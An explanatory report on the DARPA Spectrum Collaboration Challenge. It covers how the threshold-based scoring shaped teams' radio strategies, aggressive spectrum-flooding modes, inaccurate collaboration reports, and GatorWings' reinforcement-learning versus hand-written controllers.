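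Jammers transmitted noise to disrupt the competitors. They did not announce or report their transmissions, so the networks had to detect them unaided. The jamming scenario in the 2018 preliminary event surprised the teams. Quiet periods alternated with increasingly complicated noise, which began as one fixed block, then became a narrower block sweeping across 12.5 megahertz, then four such blocks crossing each other, and finally both sweeping patterns together. In the match that Yim and colleagues show, two networks stayed on the same frequencies, lost many packets and stopped earning points while the jammer was on. The third kept moving into gaps in the noise and maintained its links.

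### The match score

Embedded Intelligence Research gives the 2019 scoring rule in full. The scorekeeper divided a match into one-second periods. A network began to earn a flow's points only after it had met the flow's requirements for a set number of consecutive seconds. If it then failed to meet them for one second, it stopped earning points and had to start the count again.

*Qualification Scenarios*, part of the documentation for the Colosseum testbed, gives an example with a hold time of ten seconds. A network with flows worth 70 points a second could earn at most 70 × 170 = 11,900 points in a 180-second stage, because it earned nothing in the first ten seconds. If a brief collision with a rival made a flow fail for one second in the middle of the stage, the network would lose eleven seconds of that flow's points.

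A network's points in a given second were only an intermediate figure. Let s be that figure for one network, let m be the lowest figure among the five networks in the match, and let T be the ensemble threshold. The network's match score for that second was

- s, if m had reached T
- m, if m was below T

Suppose the threshold is 60 and the networks score 90, 80, 70, 65 and 40. The fifth is below the threshold, so all five receive 40. Then the fifth improves to 62.

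| Network | Own score | Match score when E has 40 | Match score when E has 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 90 |
| B | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| C | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| D | 65 | 40 | 65 |
| E | 40, then 62 | 40 | 62 |

E's improvement of 22 points raises A's score by 50. Even if A had to give up a channel that carried 25 of its own points to help E improve that much, it would finish with 65 instead of 40. Partial help would also benefit A, because if E rose only to 55, every network would receive 55.

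Once E was above the threshold, A had no incentive to help it further, since raising E's score from 62 to 75 would add nothing to A's. A could safely take a little spectrum from E, but pushing E down to 58 would cut A's own match score from 90 or more to 58. The best selfish strategy was to keep the weakest network just above the threshold and take the remaining spectrum. This was risky because no network could see the official scores, so each had to estimate how close the weakest was to the threshold.

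If one network crashed, the rule also gave all five a score of zero for as long as that network delivered nothing, however well the other four cooperated.

In Colosseum's example scenario, the threshold was a moderate 35 of the 70 available points. Every network had to deliver half of its traffic by value, and the networks could compete for the rest.

### Knockout rounds and the final

The tournament began with ten teams and five knockout rounds. In these rounds a team's total was the sum of its match scores, and each time the two teams with the lowest totals played off to avoid elimination.

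Each match included only five of the ten teams. If a match stayed below the threshold, as in the first version of the example, its five networks would each collect 40 points, while networks in a match like the second version would collect 73 on average. A team that kept its own match below the threshold therefore pushed itself towards elimination along with its four opponents. This deterrent weakened as the field shrank, because by the fifth round only six teams remained and only one sat out each match.

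The last round removed that pressure. The five remaining teams all played in every match and earned points by rank. If a match failed the threshold, every team got the same score, and there was no outside team to benefit. Embedded Intelligence Research concluded that a very aggressive team that jammed everyone could expect a draw at worst, while a team that held back would rank low.

In the example, E comes last with 62 points but draws with everyone at 40, so under rank scoring it would do better to stay below the threshold. In the knockout rounds, it would have scored 22 points less by making the same choice. Both stages of the championship used the same threshold formula, but the final valued the result differently, and the teams' radios became much more aggressive in the weeks before the final.

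### How the contest grew, 2017 and 2018

The earlier events were less demanding. Thirty teams from five countries signed up in 2016. *DARPA SC2 Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* (Kurien, 2018) reports that 26 of them submitted radio software for the first preliminary event in December 2017, and 19 qualified. To qualify, a network only had to show it could carry data when there was no interference. At that stage, each team had five radios, and a match had at most three networks.

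Kurien worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which designed some of the scenarios. One of them, N-Corners, tested whether a network would detect a change between two conditions. When the networks could not receive each other's signals, each did best by using the whole band. When they interfered with each other, they had to divide it. In one match, two networks adjusted to avoid each other as interference grew, while the third suffered interference from both.

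In another scenario, Interference Detective, obstacles shielded some receivers but not others, so a collision could ruin one network's link without affecting the other's. The network causing the interference could not detect it by listening and had to learn of it over the collaboration channel.

The laboratory also built practice opponents that weighed their own losses against their neighbours'. For each frequency slot, a practice network added its own packet losses to half the losses that its use of the slot caused its neighbours, then chose the slots with the lowest totals. It stopped using any slot where it did too much harm to others on every link. The competing teams could give their rivals' losses any weight they liked, so DARPA had to use the scoring to make them take those losses into account.

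Coleman and colleagues report that the ten prizes of 2017 went to the teams judged to have collaborated best. MarmotE came first, SHARE THE PIE (from the defence company BAE Systems) second, and Zylinium third.

DARPA doubled the size of each team to ten radios for the second preliminary event in December 2018 and put up to five networks into a match. Twelve of the fifteen teams reached the second round and eight the third. *Jammers, wildfires and malls* (Hill, 2018), a report from the event, describes the separate scoring rule for the third round. Each of five networks first had 5 megahertz to itself, the kind of fixed assignment that regulators make, and its performance there became its baseline. The organisers then removed the boundaries between the assignments. A team had five attempts to win a prize by beating its own baseline while the four other networks also beat theirs.

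Six of the eight teams succeeded and received $750,000 each. The others could compete for half prizes over the following weeks, which probably explains why Coleman and colleagues put the event's prize money at $6 million.

DARPA (2018) said that the round addressed the competition's essential question, whether radios sharing a band could beat a fixed allocation. A baseline suits that question because it compares each network with itself. It is less useful for picking a winner because it does not distinguish between teams that passed, and in 2019 DARPA had three unequal prizes to award. The new rule still required every network to do reasonably well, but it replaced five separate baselines with a set threshold and gave each network its own score above it. DARPA most likely made the change because it needed a ranking, though its announcements do not give a reason.

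The pass-or-fail rule had also given a team no reason to crowd its neighbours further once its network had beaten its baseline, because extra traffic earned it nothing. The 2019 rule made every additional flow valuable.

### The 2019 championship

All fifteen teams from the second event were eligible for the third year, and a play-in round reduced them to ten. The championship took place in front of an audience at a mobile phone industry trade show in Los Angeles.

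| Place | Team | Background | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GatorWings | students and professors at the University of Florida | $2 million |
| 2 | MarmotE | current and former researchers at Vanderbilt University | $1 million |
| 3 | Zylinium | a start-up of three people | $750,000 |
| 4–5 | Andersons | two hobbyists | none |
| 4–5 | Erebus | a company of three people, founded for the contest | none |

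GatorWings beat MarmotE by one point. That point was awarded for rank in the last round, not for traffic delivered, so the margin does not measure how much more data GatorWings carried.

RCR Wireless' *DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* reports that GatorWings narrowly missed elimination twice before it pulled ahead in the final. Its radios may have suited the final's rank scoring better than the cumulative scoring of the knockout rounds, but the final's modified scenarios and new obstacles, such as incumbents, may also have affected the result. The margin was so narrow that luck may account for the whole difference between first and second place.

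According to RCR Wireless, DARPA claimed at the end of the event that competitors had packed 3.5 times more wireless signals into the spectrum than current methods could. The baseline was "static or coarse spectrum-sharing", which is much vaguer than the previous year's baseline of 5 megahertz per network. In its own announcement of the winners, DARPA did not repeat the figure and said only that the radios had outperformed the status quo.

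The size of such a gain depends a lot on the scenario. Suppose five networks hold 5 megahertz each and only one has traffic. A fixed plan leaves four fifths of the band idle, and sharing can give the busy network five times as much spectrum. If all five are close together and always busy, sharing can improve very little on an even division. A figure of 3.5 is plausible for the scenarios DARPA chose, which included surges in traffic and networks far enough apart to reuse frequencies. The claim is also about "signals", and a band can hold more signals without carrying proportionally more data. The 2018 baseline test is better evidence that sharing can beat a fixed plan, although it was pass-or-fail and only six of eight teams passed.

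### What became of Colosseum

Only the last few rounds ran live in Los Angeles, but they required all of Colosseum. IEEE Spectrum's *The Forklift Ballet* describes how a contractor helped DARPA move it. Workers took it apart at the beginning of October 2019, and trucks carried it across the country. Most of the competitors, who had used it remotely for years, first saw it in Los Angeles.

Colosseum went from Los Angeles to Northeastern University's Innovation Campus instead of returning to Maryland. Northeastern's *Creating the World’s Most Powerful Emulator of Wireless Systems* described the plan for researchers to try ideas on Colosseum before taking them to outdoor test sites in a programme that the National Science Foundation supports. According to Northeastern's slides, the $20 million testbed was running and open to researchers in the foundation's community by October 2020.

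Colosseum's main use moved away from contests. Bonati and colleagues describe its use in experiments with mobile phone networks, Wi-Fi and drones, and in producing large datasets for training machine-learning systems. Some contest teams planned to test their decision software on standard 5G equipment at an outdoor site in Salt Lake City. Colosseum's public documentation still includes the qualification scenarios from the 2019 championship, with their points, hold times and thresholds.

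## How cooperative radios became aggressive

Zylinium, the three-person start-up that came third in the championship, spent most of the contest building a radio network that used as little spectrum as possible. In the last weeks it added modes that flooded the band. Embedded Intelligence Research, the team's company, wrote afterwards that it had "crafted a samurai sword for what was shaping up to be a gunfight". It said a main cause of its third-place finish was realising too late how aggressive the other teams would be.

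### A radio that left room for others

In 2017 each of Zylinium's radios listened to the band and transmitted wherever it found the least activity. Because the radios chose separately, their transmissions were scattered across the whole band, and rival networks struggled to find a gap. For the 2018 event the team gave more control to the network's gateway, which collected the radios' measurements and the frequencies that rivals had announced, then drew up a short list of channels. Each radio chose only from that list, so the network could use the same amount of spectrum while leaving steadier gaps for others.

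The gateway ranked the channels by how busy they would seem to its own radios. It calculated the distance from each radio to each rival transmitter, so a channel used by a distant rival counted as nearly empty. A channel that a passive incumbent had reserved counted as if three rival teams had requested it. Other software picked the set of flows worth the most points that the available capacity could carry and dropped the rest. The network then used only the spectrum those flows needed, and it accepted a lower score when networks that took more spectrum were in the band.

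This approach worked in 2018. When Zylinium switched off the part of its software that responded to rivals' announcements, its test scores fell steeply. DARPA listed Zylinium first among that year's six prize winners and MarmotE next. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt team wins $1M in DARPA spectrum challenge finale* (2019) gives MarmotE second place, so Zylinium probably won.

### Zylinium's two new modes

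In the 2019 practice runs, other networks took more than an equal share. Zylinium's engineers considered this a logical result of the new scoring and responded with two modes of their own.

The wide mode used much more spectrum than the network needed, and the team says this was to disrupt rivals. The extra transmissions also protected Zylinium's own data. In the last month of the contest, the team had rewritten its error correction so that a radio could send any number of redundant pieces of its data, and these pieces filled the band. A receiver that lost some pieces to interference could rebuild the data from the others. A rival could not have told from the signal whether Zylinium was attacking it or protecting its own traffic.

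The high-power mode changed how the ten radios took turns by having several transmit at once on different channels. Each could then send a stronger signal, presumably because it spread its power over fewer channels. This improved Zylinium's own links but increased interference at everyone else's receivers.

Once a second the gateway compared its own score with the scores that rivals reported, and it applied four rules:

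- If the weakest network had more than 75 percent of the ensemble threshold, Zylinium went into the wide mode.
- If Zylinium then still scored less than 80 percent of what its planning software expected, it went into the high-power mode.
- If the weakest network fell below 75 percent, Zylinium stepped down by one level every three seconds.
- If Zylinium was itself the weakest, it went straight to the top level, whatever was happening to the others.

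The engineers wrote this controller by hand and set its thresholds. In either of the new modes, the gateway also ignored announcements from rivals above the ensemble threshold and avoided only the channels of rivals below it. The team accepted more collisions with strong networks to spare the weak ones.

The 75 percent rule is odd, because networks get individual scores only when the weakest reaches 100 percent of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60 and the weakest network has 48. All five networks then score 48, so any extra flows Zylinium delivers earn it nothing. If the flooding pushes the weakest down to 40, every network, including Zylinium, loses 8 points. Zylinium probably started early because new flows earn nothing until they have been held for a set time, often ten seconds, so a network that waits for the threshold before adding flows misses those points when individual scoring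 begins.

The rule about being last fits the scoring better, since raising the lowest score helps all five. But if two networks followed it, the one in last place would flood the band, which might push the other into last place and make it flood too. Each could reach the top level within about a second but needed several seconds to come down, so both might stay near that level. Embedded Intelligence Research does not describe a match in which this happened.

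### A practice match before the final

The company describes one practice match in detail, in which five networks shared 20 megahertz. The match probably took place in the four weeks before the final, because its number is slightly higher than that of a run whose log is dated 26 September 2019. The company identifies the other four teams only by number.

In its neutral posture, Zylinium used about 7 megahertz. This was more than an even share of 4, though networks far enough apart can use the same frequencies without interfering with each other. In bursts, it used 17 of the 20 megahertz available.

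Team 1 was the weakest network for most of the match. When its reported score rose past 75 percent of the threshold, Zylinium jumped to 17 megahertz. When the score fell back, Zylinium returned to 7 megahertz, Team 1 recovered, and the cycle began again. This continued through the first two of the match's three stages.

Embedded Intelligence Research notes that Zylinium's bursts coincided with Team 1's brief spells above the threshold, and takes this as proof that the rule was working. The rule did work as designed, but the same pattern would appear if the bursts were ending those spells. One match can't settle the question, because another network was also flooding the band.

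Because of the hold time, a weak network kept losing points after such an interruption ended. If a three-second burst broke one of Team 1's flows and the hold time was ten seconds, Team 1 would lose about 13 seconds of that flow's points.

The other flooding network was Team 3, which also alternated between normal use and most of the band but took much longer to return to normal. If it also reached 17 megahertz, it and Zylinium overlapped on at least 14 of the band's 20 megahertz. Zylinium concluded that Team 3 was the more aggressive network. While Team 3 was still flooding the band, Team 1 could hardly benefit from Zylinium's quick retreat, and Team 3 could take whatever Zylinium had given up. An engineer who compared the two records would have had a reason to make Zylinium retreat more slowly.

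In the third stage, Zylinium came down in steps because it had been scoring below 80 percent of its own target and had moved past the wide mode. By then Team 1 had stopped reporting its score, so Zylinium's controller treated it as having left the match. Zylinium's next burst came when Teams 2 and 4 briefly passed the threshold. The official scoring still counted networks that stopped reporting, so the burst could not have earned Zylinium anything if Team 1 had also stopped delivering traffic.

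Zylinium's network, at least, adapted during a match without learning. It applied a few fixed thresholds to rivals' reports, and the behaviour repeated itself. The escalation stayed limited because flooding tended to lower the weakest network's score, and Zylinium retreated when that score was low. This limit existed only because the scoring rules made each network's score depend on the weakest network's.

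### What a draw was worth in the final

The last round loosened that tie, because it paid for rank and a match that failed the threshold was only a draw.

A draw could help or hurt a team, depending on where it would otherwise have finished. Suppose, with invented values, that first place in a match earns 5 points, last place earns 1, and a five-way draw gives every team the average of 3. A team heading for fourth place, worth 2 points, gains a point if its network floods the band until the match fails. A team heading for first loses 2 points by doing the same. The leader therefore still had a reason to keep the weakest network above the threshold, while the two trailing teams had a reason to push it below, and one determined team might be able to do so alone.

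The scenario made it easier to fail. According to Vanderbilt University's account, the last live round was the "trash compactor". When the band had shrunk to 5 megahertz, an even share was 1 megahertz per team, a seventh of what Zylinium had used in its neutral posture in the practice match.

The final also had few matches. MarmotE had always finished in the top three in the knockout rounds, each of which used the results of 10 to 40 matches. Its engineer Sandor Szilvasi was surprised by how much of the final depended on the last match, in which the team lost its lead and, with it, a million dollars in prize money. With so few matches, a trailing team could not wait for its average to improve, so a gamble that might end in a draw became more attractive. The published accounts do not show whether any team deliberately ruined a match.

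### Taking spectrum from the leaders

Zylinium's controller collided with strong rivals because it ignored their announcements. GatorWings, the eventual winner, chose them as targets.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Cooperative/Competitive Dynamic Spectrum Access*, Bowyer, Greene and colleagues describe the team's hand-written controller for a match with two rivals. Whenever the network received new flows to carry, the controller started with many channels, then adjusted the number as follows.

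| Reported scores | What GatorWings did |
|---|---|
| Both rivals below the threshold and far below GatorWings | Cut its channels in proportion to its lead over the better of the two |
| One rival above the threshold, the other far below | Kept the same number but avoided the struggling rival's channels |
| One or both below the threshold, but both close to it | Added one channel |
| Both above the threshold, neither ahead of GatorWings | Added one channel |
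| Both above the threshold, at least one ahead of GatorWings | Added channels in proportion to the gap |

Once it had a number, the controller filled its list of channels in a fixed order. It started with channels that it was already using alone or that nobody was using, then added those of rivals that were above the threshold or ahead of GatorWings, and finally those of struggling rivals.

Shea and Wong, the team's leaders, state the purpose in *A Deep Q-Learning Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Experiment*, a paper on a later experiment with a similar list. They write that they target higher-scoring rivals' channels to gain capacity "while also causing interference to teams that are outperforming us". They explain that interfering with a lower-scoring rival might hurt their own team by keeping that rival from reaching the threshold.

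The choice of victim mattered a great deal in the final. Suppose the threshold is 60, the leader has 90 points, GatorWings has 80 and the weakest network has 62. If GatorWings transmits over a channel that carries 15 of the leader's points, the leader drops to 75 and GatorWings moves into first place, even if its own transmission delivers nothing. If it interferes with the weakest network instead and that network loses only 3 points, the network falls below the threshold and the match ends in a draw. In the knockout rounds, interfering with the leader would have left GatorWings' own score at 80 and helped only by lowering the total of the rival least likely to be near elimination.

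Bowyer and colleagues list several weaknesses of the controller. It needed time to settle after each change in traffic, and the number of channels it aimed for could oscillate. It also could not see how far ahead a rival was if the rival reported only the threshold, which the rules allowed. In that situation it would keep adding one channel at a time until somebody's score dropped. (The team also built a version that learned from match data, which the next section covers.)

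### How the other teams handled the threshold

MarmotE's architect, Miklos Maroti, described a simpler policy to Vanderbilt University. When the other networks were above the threshold, MarmotE used full power and all the available spectrum. When any network was below it, MarmotE pulled back and helped the network reporting the lowest score.

The controller built by the SCATTER team, from Ghent University, the University of Antwerp and Rutgers University, also changed strategy at the threshold. Giannoulis, Donato and colleagues write in *Dynamic and Collaborative Spectrum Sharing* that while the match was below the threshold, the network aimed for the score of the second-weakest network plus a margin. Points beyond the weakest network's score were worthless then, so a modest target saved spectrum without making SCATTER the network that held everyone back. An "aggressiveness factor" widened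 the margin as quickly as the others' scores rose, so that SCATTER's own score would peak as the match crossed the threshold. After that it tried to maximise its score, but it switched on new flows a few at a time and waited for each group to become stable before adding more, whereas Zylinium filled most of the band in one step.

Three of the four controllers could start taking more spectrum before every network had reached the threshold. Zylinium expanded from 75 percent of the threshold, GatorWings added a channel when its rivals were close to the threshold, and SCATTER raised its target as the others' scores rose. Only MarmotE's controller, at least as Maroti describes it, waited until every network had reached the threshold. If networks like the other three met in one match, they would all be taking more spectrum just when the weakest network needed a little more to succeed, which none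 of the teams remarks on. The hold time gave each team a sensible reason to start early, and none could know that others had made the same choice.

### Giving way in 2018

Before the 2019 scoring existed, Purdue University's team, BAM! Wireless, found that yielding could put a team at a disadvantage. It had designed its 2018 network to raise the lowest score in the match. The network narrowed its channels whenever it was delivering at least two more flows than the weakest network, and it took more bandwidth or moved to other channels only after it had been the weakest for a while.

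Purdue University's *Adaptive Wireless Networks for Spectrally Efficient Communication* (2020) reports that in the baseline test for the $750,000 prizes, some network was performing poorly at the start of nearly every attempt, so BAM! Wireless narrowed its channels to make room. When its own performance eventually dropped, it tried to widen them again, but other networks already occupied most of the band. BAM! Wireless failed the test, though it ranked highest among the teams that failed.

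For the second attempt, which was for half the prize, the engineers set a minimum channel width of 288 kilohertz, and the network would not go below it however badly a rival was doing. They also improved how the radios coped with interference, and this time the team could test with all 50 radios. The network passed, but because these changes came together, the minimum width may be only part of the reason.

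Other networks filled the spectrum that BAM! Wireless gave up, even though the 2018 rules did not reward extra traffic. They probably did so because they were struggling themselves or because any radio searching for a channel took an empty one to be free. A network that gave up spectrum could not reserve it for the rival it meant to help, and the others did not have to give it back.

The same team planned to limit how far its radios would yield to incumbents. The radios lowered their power with each report of interference, but stopped at 10 decibels below normal, a tenth of the power. The team assumed that other networks would also lower their power but might be slower, and the limit was meant to keep its radios from making the whole reduction themselves. The team never tested this assumption in practice matches.

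### How much of this was a surprise

Zylinium said it was surprised, but other teams were less so. Purdue University's report, which covers work up to January 2019, nine months before the championship, includes a plan to make the network "more greedy" wherever the new scoring would reward extra flows regardless of the others. MarmotE's engineers argued several times a year over how to read the rules. Peter Volgyesi, the team leader, said that altruistic behaviour was essential for surviving the elimination rounds, while competitive behaviour was the winning strategy in the final. Szilvasi said the debate led to crucial changes of strategy even in the final weeks.

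So Zylinium mainly underestimated how far and how quickly its rivals would act on incentives that everyone could see. It is also unclear how much the delay hurt the company. Zylinium never reports comparing the same match with and without the new modes, and radios differed in other ways that mattered. MarmotE, for example, scored heavily in the wildfire scenario because it maintained a difficult aircraft link that other teams did not attempt.

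DARPA had plenty of reason to expect rivalry. DARPA's *Spectrum Challenge Final Event* describes two separate tournaments in the smaller contest of 2013–2014, one of them cooperative. Vanderbilt University's *DARPA Spectrum Challenges* calls the other the competitive track, which MarmotE won at the 2013 preliminary event. The later contest combined cooperation and competition in a single match. DARPA made the scoring more competitive in the third year, and Szilvasi said that the last phase called "not purely for cooperation but also for competitive behavior".

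The best evidence is a list of questions that DARPA put to the teams, which Embedded Intelligence Research answers one by one. DARPA asked how a network would react to a rival struggling to reach the threshold, how it would behave if it estimated that it was winning or losing, and how, when spectrum ran short, it would "decide which competitor's spectrum to attempt to use". Whoever wrote the last question assumed that the networks would take spectrum from each other. But the questions are undated, so DARPA may have written them after watching the practice matches. They also don't show that DARPA expected a team to transmit more than it needed in order to disrupt others, or had noticed that a trailing team could benefit from a draw.

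Szilvasi thought aligning the scoring with the contest's purpose was "definitely the challenge" for the organisers. Rewarding rank separated the finalists quickly, but it also gave teams a reason to lower a rival's score, which the threshold rule was meant to discourage.

Engineers made the radios more aggressive. A network could switch from 7 to 17 megahertz in about a second because engineers had written the wide mode and chosen what triggered it. They did so after studying practice matches against software that other teams had submitted for testing. When one team submitted a more aggressive version of its network, the others would meet it in practice and could respond within weeks. Any team could have declined to respond, but it would have risked losing up to $2 million.

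The same network behaved very differently towards incumbents, where the rules penalized interference. When a passive incumbent reported too much interference, Zylinium's gateway ordered the other nine radios to stop transmitting and limited itself to two short broadcasts a second until the violation ended. When the team ran five copies of its network together in the hardest radar scenario, all five reached the ensemble threshold.

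## Shared reports, false reports and learned strategies

Zylinium, GatorWings, MarmotE and SCATTER all built networks that used their rivals' reports on the collaboration channel to decide how much spectrum to take. This was worthwhile only if the reports were roughly true and contained information that a radio could not get by listening.

### What the announcements were worth

A radio can detect a signal by listening only after the signal has started. If a network announces its frequencies in advance, other networks can change frequencies before a collision breaks a flow and restarts its hold time.

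Zylinium's test scores fell when the team switched off the software that acted on rivals' announcements, leaving the radios with only their own measurements of the band. Embedded Intelligence Research calls the benefit of the announcements "huge", but it shows the result only in a plot, without stating the size of the gain or the number of matches. The test seems to have disabled only one direction of the exchange, because rivals could presumably still read Zylinium's announcements and avoid its channels.

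Stojadinovic and colleagues, who had worked on SCATTER, ran a more controlled test with their own equipment. They replaced the competing networks with simple transmitter-receiver pairs. In each one-second slot, every pair picked one of 32 channels at random. Without announcements, every pair then transmitted. With announcements, each pair learned how many others had picked its channel. If N others had, it transmitted with probability 1/(N + 1) and otherwise stayed silent for that second. The team did 500 runs of 60 seconds each.

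Suppose two pairs pick the same channel. Without announcements, both transmit and both lose nearly everything (the team measured losses above 99 percent). With announcements, each transmits half the time. Exactly one of them is on the air in half of the seconds, so each pair delivers a quarter of its packets instead of almost none. In general, a pair that shares its channel with N others succeeds with probability

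1/(N + 1) × (N/(N + 1))^N

The table applies these rules to 32 channels, assuming that a packet always arrives if nobody else is using the channel. The figures are calculated, not measured.

| Pairs | Share of packets delivered without announcements | Share delivered with announcements | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 85% | 5 |
| 16 | 62% | 71% | 9 |
| 28 | 42% | 54% | 12 |
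| 40 | 29% | 43% | 14 |

Stojadinovic and colleagues measured gains of about 5 percent with 8 pairs and just over 12 percent with 40. These figures are close to the last column, so they are evidently shares of the most a pair could deliver. Without announcements, 40 pairs would deliver 29 percent of that maximum, so a gain of 12 points is an increase of about two fifths. The paper's summary of "between 4 and 12%" therefore makes the benefit look smaller than it was.

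The design probably understates the value of announcements because a pair that found its channel occupied could only wait, not move to a free one. With 8 pairs and 32 channels, pairs that moved could have delivered everything. The design probably also overstates their value in another way, because the pairs without announcements did not listen before transmitting. The contest's networks measured the band constantly and would have avoided many of these collisions anyway. The paper's results show more variation in performance with announcements when many pairs compete, which contradicts its conclusion that announcements reduce uncertainty.

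Every pair in the experiment obeyed the back-off rule, although each had an incentive to break it. If one of two pairs on a channel ignores the announcements and always transmits, it delivers half of its packets instead of a quarter, while the pair that still backs off delivers almost none.

### Wrong positions and wrong scores

Networks above the ensemble threshold could report just the threshold. As a result, GatorWings' hand-written controller sometimes worked "in an open loop fashion", as Bowyer and colleagues put it, with no feedback on how its moves affected its rivals' scores.

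Zylinium's gateway used reported positions to predict how strongly each rival transmitter would reach its own radios. Some teams reported positions so wrong that the company capped every distance at 5,000 metres. In one match, all ten radios of a rival network were at the cap. By comparison, the greatest possible distance between two teams' radios in the Alleys of Austin scenario was 600 metres, according to Shea and Wong.

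In Zylinium's model, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance. A transmitter 200 metres away that appeared to be 5,000 metres away would therefore look 625 times weaker than it was. Its channels would seem almost free to reuse, and only the radios' own measurements of the band could correct the mistake. The collisions would also disrupt the network that sent the wrong positions.

In 2018, Purdue University's BAM! Wireless team found that the positions and frequencies its rivals reported were "frequently inaccurate", and said that this made it harder to design a more cooperative network. The team first blamed bugs in its rivals' software, then decided that the errors were probably meant to imitate real failures in satellite positioning. Some coordinates were all zeros, a point in the sea off West Africa. The team changed its software to spot such values and replace them with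 an estimate based on earlier reports and the positions of the same network's other radios.

BAM! Wireless also sent inaccurate reports. Its gateway did not always have the details it needed, so it approximated how many flows the network was delivering and how much of the time it was using each frequency. The team recommended that DARPA check the accuracy of reports on spectrum use, scores and positions.

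In the third year, a network had to pass an accuracy test to qualify. Zylinium's log gives two measures of the difference between the spectrum a network announced and the spectrum it used. Zylinium's errors were 17 percent and 5 percent, less than half the limits of 39 percent and 17 percent. After the contest, Moerman and Seskar listed the collaboration protocol as needing "further attention" in *AI-Enabled Radios for Dynamic Spectrum Sharing*, a set of slides from the SCATTER team.

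False scores could do more harm than false positions, because the controllers used scores to decide which networks to help. Bowyer and colleagues describe a practice match in which both of GatorWings' rivals reported high scores while their actual scores were low. GatorWings' hand-written controller treated them as strong rivals and kept adding channels. This probably hurt two networks that already needed help, and GatorWings' match score could be no higher than the lowest of the three networks' scores.

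Neither rival had anything to gain from overstating its score. Other teams' controllers gave way only to networks that reported low scores, so a struggling network that reported a high one would get more interference. The most likely explanation is that both networks estimated their own scores badly, as BAM! Wireless had done.

A network could have gained more by under-reporting its score. Zylinium's controller gave way to struggling networks, so a healthy one could have protected its channels by reporting a low score. The organisers' checks on reported scores might have caught this. None of the accounts from Zylinium, Purdue or GatorWings describes a rival that tried it.

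### A controller that learned

GatorWings built two controllers for the same radios. The hand-written one followed the rules described earlier, which depended on rivals' reported scores. The other used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, records the reward that follows each one, and learns to choose the actions that have brought the best rewards.

The method is called SARSA, after the five items in each record: state, action, reward, next state and next action. The program keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each of which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it corrects one entry:

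new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose an entry is 50, the reward is 8, the next entry is 60, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The estimate from this step is 8 + 0.9 × 60 = 62, so the entry rises by a tenth of the difference between 62 and 50, to 51.2.

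GatorWings used learning only to choose how much spectrum to take, because there were too many possible schedules for the program to learn everything. Its network had up to 40 channels with 10 time slots each, or 400 slots to fill, and 90 combinations of sender and receiver, which makes about 90^400 possible schedules. Ordinary optimisation software decided which flows to carry and assigned the slots, as it did with the hand-written controller.

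The team also split the problem by opponent. GatorWings could recognise rivals it had met before from the characteristics of their messages on the collaboration channel, although it did not know which team was which. It trained a separate agent, with its own table, for each rival. The state consisted of five quantities:

- GatorWings' estimate of its own score, relative to the threshold
- the rival's reported score, relative to the threshold
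- whether that rival had the lowest score in the match
- how much spectrum the rival was using
- how much of that spectrum GatorWings was using as well

The agent chose how much of the rival's spectrum GatorWings should use, and its reward was the match score. The network then combined all its agents' choices to get the number of channels it would take.

Even after the team rounded the five quantities to 10, 10, 2, 20 and 20 possible values, the reduced problem had 80,000 states, and with 20 actions each table had 1.6 million entries. If an agent made one decision a second, a 15-minute match would supply data for at most 900 entries. The team used a small neural network to estimate the missing ones. It trained the tables between matches, so an agent's policy stayed fixed during a match.

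The agents had one advantage when reports were false. In the match in which two rivals reported high scores but earned low ones, the learned controller kept its number of channels small. Bowyer and colleagues write that the algorithm apparently "understands" that these teams' reports cannot be trusted. A plainer explanation is that the table stored what had happened to the match score in earlier games with these rivals. If taking more channels had never raised the score, the entries for that action would be low, whatever the rivals reported.

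### Ten pairs of matches

To compare the two controllers, the team played practice matches in the Alleys of Austin scenario, with three networks sharing 20 megahertz. The team used one controller per match, and Colosseum picked the opponents at random. The team had 14 matches with the learned controller, and for ten of them it found a match in which the hand-written controller had faced the same two opponents.

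The scores were about equal in five of the ten pairs. The hand-written controller did better in four and the learned controller in one.

This is weak evidence about which controller was better. If the two were equally good and chance decided the five uneven pairs, one of them would win at least four of the five 37.5 percent of the time. The pairs were also poorly matched, because the same rivals could start in different positions. In the match that the learned controller won, its network was at one end of the row of three, whereas the hand-written controller's network was between two rivals. In one match that the hand-written controller won, it was already ahead in the first stage, when both controllers used the same number of channels most of the time, so the lead could not have come from the number of channels.

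Bowyer and colleagues label the eight rivals A to H. The hand-written controller's four wins all came in matches that included F or G, the two rivals that reported false scores. GatorWings never saw either of them reach the threshold. In those matches every network therefore received the weakest network's score, so GatorWings gained nothing from carrying extra traffic. The hand-written rules, which reduced the number of channels GatorWings used or avoided a struggling rival's channels, suited that situation as long as the rival reported its low score truthfully.

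The engineers' explanation for the learned controller's losses is consistent with this. Its state contained no measure of the distance between networks. A network that takes many channels scores well when the networks are far enough apart to reuse each other's frequencies. The agents trained on a mixture of layouts, so they could have learned that taking many channels was best on average, even though it did harm when the networks were close together.

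However, G appeared in three of the four wins, so the pattern may reflect one unusual opponent. At most, the sample shows that the learned controller had no clear advantage over the rules in matches that were smaller than the championship's and against rivals for which the team had training data.

### Two accounts of the winning controller

DARPA announced GatorWings' victory the day after the final and attributed it partly to machine learning. According to the announcement, the team used an AI engine "one-step beyond basic rule-based systems" and applied reinforcement learning to optimise each "pocket" of the spectrum. "Pocket" is GatorWings' word for one time slot on one channel.

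Shea, the team's co-lead, gave a different account in his talk on the lessons of the contest. According to his slides, rivals' strategies, and probably their radios, changed rapidly during the last few weeks. The learned controller "couldn't catch up", so the team switched to the hand-written one.

The slides do not say outright which controller played in the final, but they date the switch to the last weeks of the contest and mention no return to the learned version. Shea's account is the better evidence because he helped run the team and was reporting a disappointing result for a method that he and his colleagues had developed and published. DARPA may have been describing the team's work over the whole year, which did include reinforcement learning. But even the learned controller only decided how much of each rival's spectrum to use, while ordinary optimisation software filled the pockets.

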